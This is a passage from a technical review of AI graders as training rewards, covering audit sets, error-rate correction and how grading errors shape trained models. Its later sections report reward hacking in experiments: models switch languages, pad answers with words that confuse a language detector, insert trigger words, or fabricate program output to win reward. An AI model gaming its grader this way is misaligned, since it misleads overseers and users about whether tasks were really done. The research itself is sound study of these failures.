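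A confidence reward replaces the vote with the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The model can raise this score by learning to solve the problem or just by becoming more certain of its existing answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A vote between different models can correct an error that only one of them makes, but Goel and colleagues' results on shared mistakes limit how much a developer can expect from it. The graders in *No Free Labels* were still unreliable even though each verdict was the majority of five attempts.

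Developers' reports that a majority-vote reward improved a model also call for some caution. Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, certain models improved even when the rewards were random. A fair test would include a second run that rewards the same share of answers, chosen at random. If the model improves as much in that run, the votes contributed nothing.

### Work with no agreed answer

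Research proposals, designs and strategies have no answer that a program could look up, and experts often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The initial preferences were almost useless as labels, because other researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researcher was strongly confident in. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals. It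 has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with 77% of its labels.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The other models, including some that are better at most other tasks, scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% could be luck, because the margin of error is about ten points, and if all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% between a third and half of the time. But Fable 5 improved steadily with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting, which makes pure luck less likely. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

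Baig and colleagues found that some of the failure came from models giving too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions told them not to. This affected the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same prompt. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it agreed on only about four of these 18. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. A developer can easily fix both problems by hiding the prompt and averaging over the two orders, although the reported scores already include the averaging.

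A reader's comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. This objection weakens the case for the labels more than it excuses the models' performance. Experts who changed their minds after a short conversation might change them again after a week's work on the idea, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed.

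Other benchmarks use different stand-ins for quality. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals and derived soundness labels from reviewers' comments. *TastyBench* asks models to predict which papers will gain citations faster. Leading models did badly at this, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of quality.

An experiment can sometimes replace a grader's judgement of whether a proposal is good. Anthropic has built automated researchers that propose a method for fixing a fault in a model, train the model for about half an hour, and measure the result on safety benchmarks. This works only for ideas that are quick to try and whose success a benchmark can measure.

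Training adds a further difficulty because it usually needs a score for each response, not a choice between two. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that graders' numerical scores vary when the grader repeats the task, and cluster near the top of the scale. This combination is a problem for GRPO. If all eight responses in a group get 9 out of 10, the group has no effect on training. If one of them gets a 10 by chance, the mean is 9.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that response has an advantage of +2.65, exactly as if it were the only right answer in the group. One remedy is to average over the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the grader assigns to it. This gives finer scores with no random variation, but it does not remove a grader's consistent bias.

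### Facts and judgements in a rubric

Breaking a task into criteria makes it easier to grade if the criteria state facts. Rogo's *Big Finance Bench* has 15,656 criteria, an average of 17 per question, and labels each one as retrieval, definition or calculation. A response earns points for finding the right company filing even if it then miscalculates. A grader can check most such criteria by comparing a name, a date or a number, so the rubric amounts to a set of small reference answers. These can be wrong, so they need the same checks as any other answer key.

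Other criteria, such as whether an explanation is clear or a risk is acceptable, require the grader's own judgement. Models can be unreliable at making professional judgements even where the profession has formal standards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the marks a model gave in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

Many criteria that require the grader to know the right answer can be reworded so that it can check them by reading the response. For example, if a medical rubric deducts points for "recommending a dangerous drug", the grader has to know which drugs are dangerous for this patient, just as it would without a reference. If the criterion names the drugs, the grader only has to look for them. To find the criteria that still need work, a developer can have two experts apply the rubric separately to the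 same responses. If the experts disagree on a criterion about as often as the researchers in *TASTE* did at first, it isn't a sound basis for a reward.

A longer rubric also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader is right on each of 17 criteria 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on 58% of responses. Random errors partly cancel out, but the model can exploit a systematic one. If the grader mistakes a confident tone for a clear explanation, the model can earn the points for clarity on every question by sounding confident.

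A model in training also tends to earn the easiest points first, as Zhao and colleagues' model did when it started citing sources. A rising average score can therefore hide slow progress on the harder criteria.

The effects may be visible in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish which part of training caused the behavior.

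One way to limit the damage is to award points for judgement only when the factual criteria are met. The ThinkingBox tasks with rubrics use a similar rule, giving a reward only if the database is also correct. If a rubric gives 6 points for facts and 4 for the quality of the explanation, and the points are simply added, a persuasive response that gets every fact wrong can earn 4 out of 10. The condition lowers that score to 0.

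## Measuring how often a grader is wrong

A grader can do well on a fixed test and still accept nonsense in training, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader did. Before relying on a grader, a developer needs an audit set, which is a sample of answers that people have checked for correctness without using the grader.

### Building an audit set

The answers used to measure a grader's error rate should come from the model being trained, with the same questions and settings as in training. Answers to the same question tend to contain the same mistakes, so one answer to each of 200 questions is more informative than eight answers to each of 25.

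A random sample may include very few of the answers that matter most, such as right answers that the grader rejected. It helps to group the answers by difficulty, topic and grader verdict, and to sample from every group. Graders can be much worse in some areas than in others, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows for this.

Two people label each sampled answer separately, without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third person settles any disagreement. They have to use evidence beyond the answer key, because otherwise a grader that repeats the key's mistakes will look accurate. If the developer changes the grader after studying its errors, they need a fresh sample to measure the new version.

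### One grader, two sets of questions

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers to ordinary questions, of which 200 are right, and 1,000 answers to harder questions, of which 20 are right.

| | Ordinary questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
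| Total accepted | 270 | 117 |
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are right) | 70% | 16% |
| Agreement (share of verdicts that are correct) | 91% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On the harder questions, 98 of the 117 rewarded answers are wrong, yet the grader's agreement with the truth has hardly changed. A grader that rejected every answer to these questions would agree with the truth 98% of the time. Youden's J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, here 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. It is zero for any grader that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, including one that rejects everything. Precision depends on how many answers are right and J doesn't, so a developer needs both.

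Sampling by verdict complicates the calculation. Suppose people label 100 of the 270 accepted answers to ordinary questions and 100 of the 730 rejected ones. They will find about 30 wrong answers in the first group and 99 in the second. Dividing 30 by 129 gives a false positive rate of 23%, more than twice the true figure, because the sample contains too many accepted answers. Each accepted answer in the sample represents 2.7 answers and each rejected one represents 7.3, so the correct calculation is

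$$\frac{30 \times 2.7}{30 \times 2.7 + 99 \times 7.3} \approx 10\%$$

The false negative rate is harder to measure. Only about one of the 100 rejected answers will be right, so finding two instead of one would roughly double the estimate. Labelling more rejected answers helps, and so does testing the grader on answers that are right by construction, like Xin's rewritten reference answers.

### Recovering the true rate

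Once a developer knows the error rates, they can correct the grader's results on other answers that nobody has labelled. Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers, $t$ the share of right answers accepted and $f$ the share of wrong answers accepted. The grader then accepts a share

$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + J\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{J}$$

The corrected rate is (0.27 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.20 for the ordinary questions and (0.117 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.02 for the harder ones. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders.

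The share of answers a grader accepts overstates the model's accuracy when few answers are right and understates it when most are. For this grader, the wrong answers accepted and the right answers rejected cancel out when two thirds of the answers are right. The accepted share also understates progress. If the model's true accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, the accepted share rises from 27% to 44%, so a 20-point gain appears as 17 points.

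The corrected figure is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the grader scores $n$ answers and the audit set has $m_0$ wrong and $m_1$ right ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 10,000 graded answers to ordinary questions and an audit set of 100 wrong and 100 right ones, the estimate is 20% plus or minus 5.7 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. An audit set with 170 wrong answers and 30 right ones would reduce the margin to 4.7 points. Grading another 10,000 answers would barely change it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, for example ten answers of each kind, to choose the split between wrong and right answers.

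### When the correction fails

The formula gives the right result only if the error rates still apply to the new answers. If the grader accepted 12% of wrong answers to the harder questions, using the old rate of 10% would give an estimate that 4.3% of answers were right, more than twice the true 2%. If it accepted 8%, the estimate would be negative.

A grader's error rates can also differ sharply between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one model graded two others on biology questions. The grader's J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates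 for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was almost 100 points wide because J was so low for Gemma. A model also changes during training, so error rates from the first audit may not apply to its later answers.

A small audit set can be misleading even when the rates are stable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. If the model had called 10% of those pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. But three errors in 94 are also consistent with a false positive rate of 8%, which would lower the corrected figure to 2.5%.

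The study calculated its uncertainty in a way worth copying. It repeatedly resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related, and varied the two error rates each time.

The correction can also look more successful than it is. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), it changed an estimated difference between two conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points. The paper's main rater, a language model, produced an estimate of 7.0 points. The paper describes the corrected estimate as close to this, but the correction only reduced the gap from 4.3 points to 3.8.

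If a grader that looks for failures finds none, the formula has nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this case for agents that carry out customer transactions, and concludes that without people checking some of the conversations, the true failure rate could be anything. An audit can set an upper limit on that rate. If a grader reliably catches 20% of failures and flags none of 1,000 independent conversations, the $3/n$ rule gives a limit of 0.3% on the flagged rate, and dividing by 0.2 shows that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. That limit doesn't hold if the grader always misses certain kinds of failure and those kinds have become more common.

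### Combining a few labels with many grades

When people can label some of the current model's answers, prediction-powered inference is often a better choice. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the grader's average over a large batch and subtract its average error on a small random sample with labels:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (g_j - y_j)$$

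Suppose a grader accepts 27% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 and find 44 correct (22%), while the grader accepts 58 (29%). The grader's acceptance rate is 7 points too high in this sample, so the estimated share of correct answers among the 10,000 is 27% − 7% = 20%. This method is unbiased however biased the grader is, because the grader's bias affects both the 27% and the 7% by the same amount on average, and subtracting cancels it.

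With a poor grader, the result can be less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the grades by a weight calculated from the data. The weight approaches zero when the grades are uninformative. The table compares ways of using 200 labels to estimate accuracy on the ordinary questions, with 10,000 graded answers.

| Use of the 200 labels | 95% margin of error |
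|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Separate audit of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, then the correction formula | ±5.7 points |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | ±4.1 points |
| Random sample, PPI++ | ±3.6 points |
| 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, with weights | ±3.0 points |

The last method does best because it puts labels where they remove the most uncertainty. Only about 1% of the rejected answers are right, so 100 labels are enough for them. The accepted answers are a mixture of right and wrong, so they need more labels than a random sample would give them. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several graders with different costs, with more labels collected where the graders leave more uncertainty.

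Basic prediction-powered inference requires the labelled sample to resemble the batch. If a developer subtracted the 7 points measured on ordinary questions from the 11.7% accepted on the harder ones, the estimate would be 4.7%, while the correction formula gives the true 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But that advantage disappears when the error rates change. In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++, with labels for each model, was the only method to show that Gemma was ahead, although it overestimated the lead. Fresh labels for the current model are therefore the safer choice, and the formula is best kept for batches that nobody can label.

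### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

Labels are most expensive when the model in training is as good as any available grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that raw grades can then rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a grader answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly and marks responses by comparing them with its own answers. A model that gets those 70 and another 10 right scores 90, because it also matches the grader on the 20 questions they both get wrong. A better model that gets those 70 and another 20 right scores only 80, because it shares just 10 of the grader's mistakes.

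Labels can correct this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much the grades then help. Their theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores and labels on a random sample, and it applies to every unbiased method that uses only the labels and grades, without modelling how they depend on the question. If the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades, the grades can at most halve the number of labels needed. A developer who needed 1,000 labels without the grader would still need at least 500 with it, however many answers it graded.

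The proof first shows that no such method can multiply the value of the labels by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grades and the truth. It then shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and this second part has a short simplified version.

Let $b$ be the share of answers that are right. Before the grader's verdict, the variance of an answer's true score is $b(1-b)$. Afterwards it is $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of answers with that verdict that are right, and the average of $r(1-r)$ divided by $b(1-b)$ equals $1-\rho^2$. If the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right, then at least half of the answers it rejects are right. At least half of those it accepts are right too, so $r \geq \tfrac12$ for both verdicts and $r(1-r) \geq (1-r)/2$. The average of $1-r$ is $1-b$, which gives

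$$1-\rho^2 \;\geq\; \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}$$

The actual saving is often smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The grader agrees with the truth 89% of the time, but its grades increase the value of the labels by a factor of only 1.45, so 31% fewer labels are needed. In the earlier example, the factor is 2.4 for the ordinary questions, where the theorem's condition doesn't hold, and 1.16 for the harder ones. The theorem covers the harder questions if "right" and "wrong" are swapped, because the grader makes more mistakes there than the model gives right answers.

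Dorner and colleagues' experiments with 2024 models are consistent with this. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when the best models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

The limit is less restrictive when grading is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a grader with half as many errors as the model can make labels up to four times as valuable, and a weak grader with a reliable reference answer may well be that accurate. Using the grader's verdicts to choose which answers to label can also beat the limit, since the theorem assumes a random sample. In the table of methods, 200 labels chosen this way are worth nearly 700 random ones.

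### An audit of 1,200 cases

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited a rule-based checker with unusual care. In their tasks, an AI agent must write a program that reproduces the output of scientific software, such as a simulation or a 3D model. The checker runs the program on hidden inputs and compares its results with the original software's.

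The team first tuned the checker on 35,873 test cases until it made no errors on them. They then froze the checker and the procedure for making new cases. For the audit, they chose 100 tasks, two from each of the 46 software families and eight more that looked especially hard to check. They used the correct outputs to make 400 variations that should pass and 800 that should fail, for example because of a wrong unit or a distorted shape.

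The checker was right on 1,191 of the 1,200 cases (99.25%). It accepted 3 of the 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of the 400 valid ones, so J was 0.98. All six rejections were among the 24 valid geometric outputs, where the checker failed to recognise the same surface divided into different polygons. For geometry alone, J was about 0.73. Only the breakdown by type of output shows that the checker rejected a quarter of the valid shapes. With only 24 cases, the true share could be from about 10% to 47%.

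Two annotators then independently reviewed 200 of the cases, one valid and one invalid from each task, without seeing the intended label or the checker's verdict. They agreed on 192, and the team settled the other eight. The checker matched the final human judgement on 98 of 100 valid outputs and 98 of 100 invalid ones. The intended labels also disagreed with the human judgement on four cases, an error rate of 2%. That is larger than the 0.75% error rate the labels were supposed to measure, so the 98% from the human review is the safer figure to quote.

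The difference matters when few answers are right. On 100 tasks that Qwen3.8-Max had failed three times, the checker accepted 44 of 800 attempts by eight models. If it accepts 0.38% of wrong attempts, about 3 of those 44 are wrong, but if it accepts 2%, about 15 are. The real rate is probably nearer 0.38%, because a program has to pass on every hidden input. The audit doesn't establish this, because it tested altered correct outputs rather than programs that models had written. A developer who copies the design should add a sample of real attempts.

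### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for reports that use model graders, and Xin adds the grader's version and settings and the share of answers on which it returned a verdict. Together with the lessons from the audits, a useful report contains:

- the grader's version, prompt and settings, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the audit set
- which model and stage of training the answers came from, and how the developer sampled them
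- who labelled the answers, what they could see, and how often they disagreed before a third person decided
- the number of right and wrong answers that the grader accepted and rejected, with crashes counted separately, for each topic and level of difficulty
- both error rates and J, with confidence intervals even where the audit found no errors, and precision at the share of right answers expected in training
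- the raw and corrected accuracy, with the method of correction and the source of the error rates
- separate error rates for each model, if the report compares models.

When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

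## What grading errors do to the trained model

An audit can establish that a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but not how good a model will be after thousands of updates based on its grades. Some researchers find that grading errors only slow training down, so a developer can make up for them with more computing power. Others find that models stop improving early or lose abilities they had. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of error they studied.

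### Why random errors might only cost time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the clearest argument that errors only slow training. They assume that the grader's mistakes are random. It accepts any right answer with probability $t$ and any wrong answer with probability $f$, whatever else the answer contains. The effect on GRPO then follows in three steps:

1. Right answers score $t$ on average and wrong ones score $f$, so the difference is $t - f$, which is Youden's J.
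2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score, which leaves the difference unchanged.
3. It divides by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{t - f}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers the grader accepts. The formula for $\sigma$ assumes a large group.

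Suppose 20% of the answers are right. With a perfect grader, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the gap is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The grader with a J of 0.85 accepts 27% of the answers, so $\sigma$ is 0.444 and the gap is 0.85/0.444 = 1.9. Training still favors right answers over wrong ones, but only about three quarters as strongly.

Rad and colleagues then work out how the share of wrong answers, $w$, changes as training proceeds. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the rate of change is

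$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $s$ counts training steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If J is above zero, $w$ keeps falling towards zero, however poor the grader. If J is zero, training has no direction. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. The model must also give a right answer occasionally, because at $w = 1$ there is nothing to reinforce.

On this account, a grader with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy, but only roughly, because $\sigma$ also changes. If 2% of the answers are right, the grader with a J of 0.85 reduces the gap from 7.1 to 2.6, so it loses almost two thirds of the signal on the questions the model most needs to learn. Late in training, the delay depends on false negatives. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/s^2$, and cutting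 it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many steps. But if the grader rejects some right answers, the share falls in proportion to $1/s$, and the same improvement takes ten times as many steps.

Random errors can also change where training ends if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the final accuracy is then lower with a noisy grader than with a perfect one. In their analysis, each update produces a share of right answers of

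$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\theta_0}{\theta_0}\,e^{-J/(\beta\sigma)}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the share before training, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma$ comes from the model's current answers. If $\theta_0$ is 20% and $\beta$ is 1, repeated updates settle at 68% with a perfect grader and 59% with the grader whose J is 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both settle at almost exactly 100%. The theorem therefore matters for a developer who uses a strong penalty, and very little for one who uses a weak one.

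### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty. A program ran the tests, then randomly changed the results to produce a chosen J. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

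| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the size of the collapse in the last row does not. A J of −0.1 should lower accuracy more gently than a J of 0.3 raises it, yet the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that its responses may have become too long. The software gave a zero to any response it cut off, which would have lowered J further. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy graders would eventually have produced equally good models, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

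The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, with false positives doing more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-training rates, but those rates favour a grader that never rejects right answers, which is the opposite of this result. The gap formula explains the result better, and the table below applies it to the same two graders.

| Share of answers that are right | Gap, perfect grader | Gap, 70% of right answers rejected | Gap, 70% of wrong answers accepted |
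|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

False positives outnumber the accepted right answers when few answers are right, and false negatives outnumber the rejected wrong answers when most are right. The difference is smaller in practice than in the table, which assumes large groups. In groups of eight with 10% right answers, the gaps are 0.76 and 0.60, because a grader that rejects most right answers often accepts nothing.

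In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used programming problems that their model solved more often, and found the reverse of Rad and colleagues' result. With GRPO and a J of 0.75, rejecting a quarter of the right programs damaged the training signal more than accepting a quarter of the wrong ones. The model trained with false negatives passed on 60.8% of its training attempts, compared with 69.6% for the model trained with an accurate grader. The formula also predicts that false negatives do more harm when about 70% of answers are right. On problems kept out of training, false negatives again did more harm, by 1.9 points, but that difference could have been chance.

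The effect of grading errors also depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate accepted answers and discards rejected ones. Hiding three quarters of the right answers to each problem made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Replacing a quarter of the training answers with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.6 points. A false negative in this method only withholds one of several good examples, while in GRPO it pushes the model away from a right answer.

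### Errors that hit a whole group

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had already reported that training tolerates many random errors. According to later accounts, flipping up to 40% of the rewards only slightly reduced their model's performance. A J of 0.2 should still allow learning, though slowly.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied both the number and arrangement of grading errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises from MBPP, scoring each program by the share of its three tests that it passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures for a whole group. They redrew these errors each time the model returned to an exercise.

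With inversion rates up to 20%, the model's average score on 90 other exercises stayed within one point of the 89.0% it reached with accurate tests. At 30%, it was two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. The true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and that range doesn't account for the small number of exercises.

Inverting a whole group does less harm than it may seem to. If every score $r$ becomes $1 - r$, every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. When this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

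$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

With 20% of groups inverted, the model therefore gets 60% of the normal push in the right direction. Inverting individual answers changes which ones look best within the group, and this seems to do more harm. The best score during training was 90.0% with accurate tests. At an error rate of 10%, it was 89.1% with whole groups inverted, 86.4% with individual answers inverted and 85.4% with individual test results inverted. The last two error types had only two runs each.

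These models also received some reliable feedback, because the team left the penalty for missing code blocks unchanged. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish a response in the required format. In a smaller test on science questions, models scored 60.0% when trained without grading errors and 60.3% when trained with 30% of groups inverted, but each figure is the best score from a single run.

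An earlier version of the paper concluded that precision matters more than recall, the share of right answers accepted. The revised version withdraws this as a general claim because the experiment couldn't test it. The grades of a group's right answers all flipped together with one probability, and the grades of its wrong answers all flipped together with another. If neither set flips, the group trains the model normally. If both flip, every advantage reverses. If only one flips, every answer gets the same score and the group has no effect. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the chance of any of these outcomes, so false positives and false negatives have identical effects by design.

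Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 70.4%, then declined while the grader's rewards kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct results. One run with each grader isn't enough to establish why the smaller one was so much worse, but its errors came from the content of the programs, and the trained model could learn from them.

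### Training on answers that are really wrong

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, provided the most surprising evidence that training can tolerate grading errors. They trained models on mathematics problems whose recorded answers were supposedly all wrong, and reported accuracy within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. They argued that training mostly brings out reasoning the model learned earlier, so the rewards need not be right.

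Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers in that dataset were right, and removed those problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems, which had wrong answers. Compared with a model trained on correct answers, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 10.0 points lower on AIME, and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

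Shao and colleagues' finding partly holds up. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong answers still did better than the untrained model, probably because it had learned the answer format. With several attempts per problem, the untrained model solved up to 6.1 percentage points more of the problems. Training had made the model more consistent but had not enabled it to solve more problems.

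This result doesn't fit a simple reading of J either. If every recorded answer is wrong, the grader accepts no right answers and some wrong ones, so J is negative and accuracy should collapse. But Rad and colleagues' equation describes the questions in the training set, and Zhu and Kang tested on different ones. A habit learned in training, such as boxing the answer, carries over to new questions, while a wrong answer to one problem does not.

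The recorded answers in this dataset were mistakes the same model had made, so it could match them easily. Average rewards were 149% higher than with correct answers, and the model's responses became less varied. They were also 5% to 24% shorter, perhaps because reaching a familiar mistake takes less work than solving the problem.

Random answers did more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the recorded answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a recorded answer affects training only if the model can produce it. A random number will usually match none of the model's answers. But when exactly one answer in Zhu and Kang's groups of 16 matches by accident, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Nearly all the reinforcement would then go to lucky guesses,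 which may explain the drop in accuracy.

Few developers would train on an answer key that is entirely wrong. With 10% wrong answers, the drop was about 1.5 points, and it grew steadily as the share of wrong answers increased. A 1.5-point drop is modest, but it is comparable to many of the gains that researchers report for new training methods.

The results on BIRD, the database dataset, are closer to ordinary practice because people made the errors by accident. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 original items and on the same items after correcting 372 of them. Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected set. Each run went through the items ten times, so a faulty query could reward the same mistake on every pass. BIRD's error rate is extreme, but a dataset with a few per cent of wrong answers should reduce scores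 much less.

### Errors that a model can learn to use

Some grading errors follow a pattern across all questions, whereas a wrong key affects only one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn such a pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They deliberately introduced faults into the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a close variant of GRPO. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached 90% with a perfect checker. Every training step used new sums, so the models couldn't memorise answers.

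| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

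The models got past systematic false negatives by changing how they wrote. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. Final accuracy doesn't reflect these habits, which few developers would want in a finished model. If the checker rejects every correct answer on some topic, the model can't get around the error and learns nothing about that topic.

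When the checker accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Training stalled because nearly every answer scored 1. The models had learned to estimate the sums, but exact answers earned no more reward than close ones.

The two trigger words led to different results because each goes with a different way of answering. A model that learned to say "Certainly" put the word before its usual working, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something like a Python program and then made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

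Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern. They calculate each answer's advantage using the true scores, then average it over the answers that contain the pattern:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

Here $S$ is the set of answers with the pattern. In a group of eight with two right answers, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. $C$ is +0.58 if the pattern appears in one right and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

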